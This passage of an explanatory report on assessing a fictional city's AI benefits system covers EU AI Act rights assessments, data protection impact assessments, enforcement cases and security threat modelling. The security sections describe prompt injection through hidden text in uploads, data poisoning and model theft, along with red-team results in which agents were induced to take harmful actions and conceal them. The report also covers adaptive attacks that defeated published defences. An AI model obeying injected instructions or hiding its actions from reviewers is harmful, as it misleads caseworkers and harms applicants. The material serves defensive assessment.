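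A longer form also does little for a team that cannot answer the short one. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight people there. Product teams did not know how to evaluate their systems for fairness or adequate representation, and they also faced ageing software, unclear responsibilities and competing priorities. The assessments involved no direct contact with people the systems might have harmed, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

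### Stories and lists from language models

Some developers make little effort to work out who their systems could harm. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation over several months of 2023. One data scientist skipped a template's fairness sections, and one team filled in its templates after the fact to show clients that it had complied.

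The researchers then used a language model to write short stories about harms that a developer's own product might cause. In one, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the one employee who relies on it is trapped for hours. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, at first without stories and then with either plain stories or vivid, surprising ones like this:

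| Group | Average time without stories | Average time with stories | New categories of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

Both groups did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change within each group but cannot easily explain the gap between them. The extra minutes may reflect confusion as much as thought, but the extra categories suggest that the vivid stories did help. Such stories could also lead a team to focus on dramatic accidents rather than dull, frequent harms, which is a good reason to estimate likelihood afterwards.

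Other tools work from a description of the product. As *RiskLens* (2026) explains, AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could hurt different groups, while ExploreGen generates possible uses and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk levels. Farsight retrieves reports of real incidents that resemble what the developer is building, and a sceptical manager will find a real incident harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one.

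Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 people. For a companionship chatbot, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. For software that helps allocate donated kidneys, they listed 46 and 42. Raters scored the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks as more plausible and more severe, but found no such difference for the kidney risks. The larger gain for the kidney software was in safeguards, of which teams with AI listed 59 and teams without it listed 29.

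These totals come from very few teams, so one talkative group could shift the result. The design implies three teams with AI and three without for the chatbot, and two of each for the kidney software. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have recognised a good point about transplants. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed, so today's teams might get more help with specialist subjects.

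The participants' comments on working with the tool may stay relevant longer. They disliked an early version that offered ideas unprompted, and one called it patronising. Most preferred to think for themselves first and to use the AI when they were stuck or had a pile of notes to sort. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, and those mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. People came up with more of the slow, system-wide harms. One participant admitted that the group became less critical of the tool when time was short, which is when busy staff would be most tempted to use it.

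Language models can also draft the engineering analyses. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive paperwork of STPA, where every requirement has to trace back to a hazard and a loss. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of existing research, finds that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. The city could reasonably let a model add rows to its FMEA table and have its own staff do the scoring.

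### Asking the people affected

Applicants know what it is like to wait for a payment in this city, and neither a form nor a language model can substitute for that experience. Consulting them is the most direct way to find harms that staff have not imagined, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on their answers.

*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a case in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council directed staff to find out whether object detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle driven around one district, and companies used the images to train their software to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish, tents and vehicles that people were living in. The city's digital privacy office worked with Data & Society on an impact assessment in which local organisations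 could respond to the pilot.

Many residents wanted to know the software's purpose and feared that the city would use it to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which would not have come up in an accuracy test. Most of the residents the researchers heard from worked for immigrants' rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. An organisation is easier to reach than someone who sleeps in a van, but it may have different priorities.

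During the assessment, *The Guardian* ran a front-page article about the pilot. After the public outcry that followed, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its goals and concentrated on road safety, which residents had raised as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese say the article did more than the assessment to make the city respond. Their account is credible because they were writing about their own project and had little reason to play down its influence. But this is a single case, and we can't know what the city would have done without the article.

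They recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and hold sessions in public, with some separate meetings for the people most at risk. City staff told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But assessors often depend on the developer or deployer for access to the system, and an organisation that expects bad headlines from a public assessment may refuse to give it.

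People also need something readable before they can comment. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the American public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full assessment report and others from a short card listing the main risks, benefits and safeguards. In all three groups, those with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. But a card lists the harms assessors have already thought of, so it could narrow people's attention in the same way as a questionnaire.

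The fictional city could therefore describe the system to applicants first, ask what worries them, and only then hand out its own list of harms. It should do this before signing a contract with the provider, and the official who can stop the project should attend. Suppose a single father says that the benefits office always calls during his shift and closes the file if he does not answer. This practice predates both models and appears in no description of them, but it may determine whether a check delays his family's benefits by a week or a month.

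## Checking legal duties and fundamental rights before use

The city now has a list of people its benefits system could harm. It also has to find out whether the law allows the system, and on what conditions. A late payment matters to both the list and the legal check, because it could make a family miss its rent and may also deprive the family of something it has a legal right to.

### From a law to a question

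Legislators write for thousands of organisations, so they use general terms. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires the city to use no more personal data than it needs. "Do we comply with data minimisation?" is too general a question for an analyst to test, but an analyst can test whether the ranking model works as well without applicants' past addresses. Lawyers and analysts therefore go through each law together, rewrite its duties as questions about this system, and note what evidence would settle each one.

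| Duty or right | Question about the benefits system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the personal data needed (GDPR) | Does the model find as many errors without past addresses? | Test results with and without them |
| Non-discrimination (EU Charter of Fundamental Rights) | Does the model select single parents more often than other applicants whose forms are equally accurate? | A random sample of applications that caseworkers have checked in full |
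| Social assistance (Charter) | How long can a check hold up a payment? | Dates in the case files |
| Effective remedy (Charter) | Can applicants find out that a model selected them, and challenge the result? | The city's letters, and a trial complaint |

A ready-made form can help with listing the duties. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, is 64 pages long and has headings for the legal basis, children's data, accuracy, storage and many other topics. Anyone using it is unlikely to forget a whole duty, but someone who knows the ranking model still has to raise the question about past addresses.

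### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and apps that undress people in photographs. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest duties. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no duties for the many remaining systems.

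The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or its use may appear in Annex III, a list that covers eligibility for public benefits. The Act's exemptions do not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data. The ranking model appears to do this, so the exemption for preparatory tasks is unlikely to help the city.

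The duties arrive in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most rules outside the high-risk category |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
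| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

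The last date in the table creates an odd incentive to launch early. If the city launches in November 2027, it could have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design before then. A neighbouring city that launches in December 2027 has to comply at once, although its applicants face the same risks.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Providers of high-risk systems must show that their systems meet the Act's technical requirements. Certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which examines how the system will affect people in the setting where the deployer plans to use it.

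The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. The duty also falls on anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt. A retailer that uses AI to sort job applications is also exempt, even though that use is high-risk. The European Parliament had wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a FRIA. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises the narrower scope.

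The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, lists six elements. The city might fill them in like this:

| Element in Article 27(1) | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes that will use the system | The model selects 2,000 applications a year; caseworkers read the summaries, then pay, refuse or ask for documents |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Every working day for two years |
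| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their children and landlords, especially single parents and people with an illness or disability |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | A late payment leads to missed rent; a summary omits a certificate and the city refuses someone who qualifies |
| (e) Human oversight, following the instructions for use | A caseworker opens the original documents before refusing anyone |
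| (f) What happens if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Provisional payment after ten working days; the head of the benefits office can switch the ranking off; a named official handles complaints |

Most of this could come from the city's impact assessment. The law lets a deployer rely on its own earlier FRIA in similar cases, or on an assessment by the provider. An assessment by the company that sold the language model would help with (d), but that company has not dealt with the city's applicants.

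Article 27 sets no scale for how serious a risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research projects, as expert advice rather than official guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. If the city added everything into one total, as Canada's questionnaire does, low risks to free expression and a dozen other rights could hide a grave risk to social assistance.

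After finishing the FRIA, the city sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Unlike the Wyoming drillers, the city does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, where journalists and applicants' groups can read it.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. Afterwards, the city must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed, which leaves much to the city's judgment. If caseworkers stop opening the original documents, for example, element (e) has changed, but the city won't update the assessment unless someone notices.

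The template is still a draft. The European Commission published it with an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026, as described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Its AI Office wrote the questions with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the order of Article 27(1). Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers can apply by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

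### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

The city has to do some of its legal work before 2027, because the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. EU guidelines list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require a DPIA. The benefits system has at least five: it scores people, processes data on a large scale, uses new technology, relies on sensitive medical data, and has many vulnerable applicants.

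Chiara and Galli, in *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*, compare the two assessments. These are the differences that matter most to the city:

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
| What it examines | The processing of personal data and its risks to people's rights | The use of a high-risk AI system, with or without personal data |
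| Necessity and proportionality | Required | Not among the six elements |
| Views of affected people | Required where appropriate | Not required |
| If the risk stays high after safeguards | Consult the data protection authority before starting | No separate step; the deployer notifies its regulator of the results in every case |

Under the original AI Act, a FRIA was meant to "complement" an existing DPIA, which left deployers unsure how much they had to repeat. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The city can therefore describe its data and safeguards once.

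However, copying the DPIA into the FRIA also carries over anything the DPIA missed. The GDPR refers to risks to rights and freedoms in general, but Chiara and Galli find that widely used DPIA methods still concentrate on privacy and data security. Using such a method, the city would carefully record who can open applicants' medical certificates but might never check whether single parents wait longer for their money.

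Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had worked on DPIAs and received 29 usable answers in March and April 2025. In 45% of cases, the team had only two to four members. About 90% used text templates, often ones they had developed themselves, and two respondents reported using specialised software. Data protection officers and IT experts sat on more than four-fifths of the teams. Representatives of the people whose data was at stake sat on 17% of the teams, or about five of the 29, and outside companies that process the data sat on 14%.

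That last figure is a concern for the city, which needs the provider's help to carry out a DPIA on the summaries. Twenty-nine answers are too few for precise percentages. The researchers also found respondents through professional associations and LinkedIn, where they were likely to reach people who take data protection seriously, so typical practice may well be worse.

The Parliament had wanted deployers to involve representatives of affected people, including equality bodies and consumer agencies, in the FRIA as far as possible. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025), in *Governing AI Through Assessment*, point out that the final law dropped this. Organisations seldom include such people in DPIAs, even though the GDPR asks for their views, so few are likely to invite them to a FRIA voluntarily.

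### Is the ranking model proportionate?

Under the Charter, a public body may limit the rights to privacy and social assistance only if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. Lawyers usually examine proportionality in four steps: a legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance.

The city aims to find payments that are too high or too low before the money goes out. This aim is legitimate and, unlike "modernising the benefits office", specific enough to measure the system against.

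Suitability means that the system serves the aim. Suppose that, in a trial on past applications, the model's 2,000 selections contain 400 errors and 2,000 random selections contain 120. The model is suitable because it finds far more errors than random selection. If it had found only 125, the city would have had little reason to analyse people's data.

A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work as well. The analysts first try a simple rule that selects applications where the declared income differs from tax records. The rule needs only two numbers per applicant, but it finds 260 errors and the model finds 400, so it does not work as well. Then they remove past addresses from the model, because someone who moves often may have fled a violent partner. The model now finds 396 errors. A city that wanted to keep the addresses could call them necessary because of the four errors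 it would otherwise miss. Almost any extra data improves a model slightly, so necessity is a weak test when an organisation applies it to itself.

Using the address data fails the balancing test, because finding four more errors does not justify flagging people for having moved. The city removes the data and compares the remaining model with the simple rule. Each leads to 2,000 checks, but the model finds 136 more errors, worth about €82,000 a year at an average of €600 each. The model also selects 500 single parents, compared with 350 under the rule. On the impact assessment's estimates, 15 more of these families then get their money a month late, and the provisional payment reduces that number to one or two.

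The city has a fair case for using the model if the provisional payment is in place. Otherwise, correcting €82,000 of payments would leave 15 families unable to pay their rent, and there is no formula for weighing that harm against the money. The official has to write down the reasoning so that a court can review it and disagree.

In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine records from several agencies and flag possible benefit fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

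The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives a written example of this reasoning. It justifies the limits that its new ban on intimate images places on free expression and the freedom to run a business. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, does not apply when the person depicted consents, and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers of general image software. A city could justify its own system in the same way, by stating the exact limits of its interference with rights.

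### Fifteen Dutch algorithms

In 2021 the Data School at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry. From autumn 2023 to spring 2024, the Data School and a government IT group helped various Dutch public bodies apply it to 15 of their algorithms.

FRAIA is a structured discussion, which guides led in the pilot. Participants with different jobs, such as managers, lawyers and data specialists, first discuss why they want an algorithm. They then discuss the data and the model, followed by what staff will do with the output. In the last part, they consider which rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, and work through suitability, necessity and balance.

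Utrecht University reports that participants were always positively surprised by the process and its outcome. This is encouraging, because people who expect a form to be pointless tend to fill it in carelessly. But the university's Data School designed the method, helped run the pilot and teaches courses in it, so it is not a neutral judge. Participants can also enjoy a discussion that changes nothing. An outside evaluator would need to record the staff hours and compare each algorithm before and after the assessment, including any that the owner abandoned. The method also relies on guides to lead the sessions, and a small municipality may not have anyone who can do this.

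### When a platform skips the assessment

No regulator has enforced the FRIA yet, so the best evidence on enforcement comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Every year, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to society. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

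In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings that month because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them within days. It then committed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one to get around the withdrawal. In August 2024 the Commission made these commitments legally binding and closed the case without a fine.

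The case took under four months. It was simple for the regulator, which could point to a missing document and did not have to prove that the rewards had made any child addicted.

The case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has moved more slowly. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make children appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to EUbusiness, one question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the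 announcement, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X had decided for itself what to include in the reports. Vergnolle argues that they should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that.

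The omission will also matter under the AI Act. For AI built into a very large platform, the 2026 amendment makes the DSA's risk reports and audits the starting point for assessing the system. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of these documents, regulators under both laws will have no assessment of it to start from.

The Commission is also willing to judge whether an assessment is good enough. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), it reached the preliminary view in November 2026 that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its *For You* feed can draw people into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. TikTok can still contest this. Judging whether a risk assessment is thorough enough takes far more expertise than checking whether one exists.

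National authorities will oversee most FRIAs, but they have fewer specialists than the Commission and many more organisations to supervise. Each member state also decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A city that skips its FRIA may therefore face few consequences beyond damage to its reputation.

### Paperwork and cost

Critics expect many fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to become mere paperwork. CECU complains that the procedural safeguards are minimal, and Masai and colleagues describe the AI Act as enforced self-regulation, in which organisations judge their own systems within broad legal aims. The risk reports published under the Digital Services Act give these critics some support. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the reports legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and their outlet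 built a searchable library so that people could query them through an AI assistant.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), takes public authorities through five phases. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* presents it as a way to keep FRIAs from becoming formal exercises. Better guidance is one response to that risk. It can help officials who want to do the assessment well, but has little effect on those who only want to finish it quickly.

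A stronger reply is that even a poor assessment leaves a record. The phrase "low risk item" damages X because X had to write it down. Similarly, if a city states in its FRIA that caseworkers open every original document, an auditor can check that claim and a refused applicant's lawyer can quote it.

The Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the planned Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000. It expected users to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures are little help in estimating the cost of an FRIA, because the Commission's original proposal did not include one. The 2026 amendment calls the burden of complying with the Act "heavier than expected" but gives no amount.

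If five people spend four days each on the city's FRIA, and a day's work costs €400, the assessment would cost roughly €8,000, or 20 cents per application in the first year. A private clinic that uses a high-risk system on 200 patients would pay €40 per patient for the same work. The clinic would benefit most from reusing parts of a DPIA or of the provider's assessment, but it is also the deployer most likely to copy an answer without checking that it fits.

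## Finding security weaknesses before release

Impact assessments mostly cover accidents and careless use, while security staff handle deliberate attacks. An accidental fault might spoil one summary in 100, but an attacker who finds a fault can use it every time. Before release, the city therefore also writes a threat model, which analyzes who might attack the system and how, and lets testers try the attacks. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, calls for both.

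### A threat model for the benefits system

Staff start with the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, and end with the residual risk. For the white-text trick, the result could look like this:

| Step | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| Assets | Correct payments, applicants' personal data, the ranking model |
| Attackers and aims | An applicant who wants money without qualifying for it; a criminal who wants personal data; an employee who wants to help a friend |
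| Entry points | The upload page, the benefits office's email, the connection to the provider, the data used for training |
| Trust boundaries | Where a document enters the city's network; where its text enters the language model |
| Possible attack | Hidden text instructs the model to describe an incomplete file as complete |
| Safeguards | Software flags text that a human reader could not see; the model can read only the file in front of it; caseworkers open some of the originals |
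| Residual risk | An instruction that the software misses, in a file whose originals nobody opens |

A trust boundary is a point where material from someone the city does not control reaches something the city relies on. Every upload page has one, and a virus scanner usually protects it. The language model adds another, which is harder to protect because the model receives the city's instructions and the applicant's document as a single stream of text. It may follow a sentence in the document as if the city had written it. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection, which is direct when the user types the instruction and indirect when the instruction is inside a document, web page or email that the model reads.

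The threat model also shows a gap in the earlier safeguards. Staff must open the originals before every refusal, which protects honest applicants, but they can pay a dishonest applicant without opening them. The city could require staff to open the originals before every payment too, but then the summaries would save little time. If staff instead check a random one in ten approvals, plus every file the software flags, nine out of ten manipulated summaries that get past the software would still lead to a payment. The official who approves the release has to accept that or pay for more checks.

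ETSI requires developers to tell the organisations using their systems about any threat they cannot resolve, so the city should expect its provider to be frank about prompt injection. Staff must also revisit the analysis whenever someone changes a setting. ETSI warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk despite the safeguards.

### Poisoned data, leaks, theft and excessive permissions

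An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it by slipping malicious examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning. The city retrains its ranking model on old applications, so a dishonest adviser who files hundreds of applications could gradually train the model to treat a certain kind of false claim as harmless. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where public training data came from, so they can at least check whether a reported attack affects them.

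Models can also leak personal data. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the data. Membership alone can be sensitive. Everyone in the ranking model's training data has applied for benefits, and some of them would not want an employer to know.

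A thief might copy the ranking model's files, or send it many queries and build an imitation from the answers. The city should worry about this more than about the white text. Most applications never get a manual check, so a dishonest applicant gains more from knowing how to avoid one than from fooling the summary after being selected for one. ETSI requires developers who offer outside access to a model to guard against such attacks, for example by limiting how fast anyone can send queries. The city can go further by not showing scores to anyone outside the benefits office.

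Permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. The city's language model only writes summaries. If the city turned it into an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or changing records, a hidden instruction could make it release a payment or send out another applicant's file. ETSI allows an AI system only the permissions it needs to function. This limit is harder to enforce for an agent than for a phone app. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that Android checks permissions when an app requests a protected service, whereas an agent that operates a website produces only clicks and keystrokes. It is difficult to write a rule against refunds over €500 in those terms.

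Developers cannot simply tell an agent to ignore all outside text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that an agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, so some outside text is supposed to change what the agent does.

### Catalogues and standards

A single city's staff will not think of every attack, so they work from public lists. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 15 tactics (attackers' goals at each stage), 66 techniques for reaching them, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. That version also introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique. A technique graded "feasible", for example, has worked in a research setting. A city with little money can use the grades to deal first with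 attacks that people have carried out in practice.

ATLAS also helps identify where to intervene. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for techniques that attackers could hardly do without. Blocking one of these techniques stops several attacks at once. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommends that teams consider ATLAS for threat modelling. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

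OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a much shorter list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to it, and OWASP describes it as a starting point. The city would need the list only if it gave the language model tasks other than summarising.

ETSI's standard adds duties and assigns them by role. The city is a "system operator" for the language model and both developer and operator for the ranking model, so it has more duties for the ranking model, which it built itself. A companion ETSI document covers how to check whether an organisation meets the provisions.

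The US standards agency NIST is working at a more detailed level. It already has a large catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt them to five kinds of AI use. Two of these, generative assistants and predictive models, match the city's two components. (The title referred to "AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The overlay for predictive models was still an outline when NIST (2026) put it up for discussion in January. NIST is also drafting a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises comments for the next draft.

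None of these documents gives the probability that somebody will attack this city or that an attack would work. Testers can help estimate the second.

### How red teams keep score

Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail. The city gives testers a copy of the system with invented applicants and decides beforehand what counts as a successful attack, such as a summary that marks a file as complete when the medical certificate is missing. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

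The best public evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a three-week competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled part of one document, email or web page it would read. In one, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

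In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two automatic checks. A program looked for the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid what had happened. Concealment matters for the city too, because a caseworker who sees no sign of trouble in a summary has no reason to open the file.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Some of the researchers worked for companies whose models were in the competition, including Anthropic, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism harder.

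The attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the reply, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, and a developer could honestly publish either number.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The city would therefore learn little about the risk from uploaded documents by having somebody type hostile requests into a chat window. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's more recent results, with low failure rates for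 direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate per attempt looks reassuring until somebody tries repeatedly. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that one result tells you nothing about the next, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

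chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and 100 attempts, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, and the chance of at least one success is 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a benchmark by Gray Swan shows how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates, set here beside what the formula predicts from the first one:

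| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates here, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of a set of scenarios fall to 2% of attempts and the other half never fall. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 43% of them, because further attempts on the impossible half achieve nothing. The competition shows this unevenness too. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If they had been independent and evenly spread, a 0.5% success rate would have broken about 30 scenarios. Attackers broke 13. (They did not in fact spread their efforts evenly, so the comparison is rough.)

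*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each reply learns where a defence works and where it fails, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. VentureBeat reports that when the testing firm Promptfoo tried to get OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break its rules, Promptfoo's success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% once it could continue over several turns of conversation. Attackers also learn from each other. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

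The formula's result can therefore be too high or too low. It is a useful warning against reading 1% as "safe", but the city should not put it in the risk table as a forecast.

### What a low rate leaves open

Developers publish such rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat compared two cards from spring 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 environments, where 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. None succeeded when the safeguards were on and the model's step-by-step reasoning was off. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and reported a robustness score in which higher is better. Buyers cannot use these cards to rank the two models because the tests and measures differ.

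The safeguards have a large effect, so the city has to find out whether the version it is buying includes them. Anthropic's figures also show why evaluators should report a rate per scenario alongside the rate per attempt. The rate per scenario is the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked. An applicant attacking the city's system has to succeed only in that one environment.

A test that finds no failures may have been too short to reveal a small failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures in its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, does not establish reliability across settings. A model that does well against one kind of attack may also do worse elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every prompt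 injection test reported, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

The most serious doubt about these tests is whether their attackers are strong enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One simple defence marked the trusted text with special symbols, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted document. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search that kept revising its attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In an online contest, more than 500 participants collectively beat every scenario in which the fixed attacks had failed.

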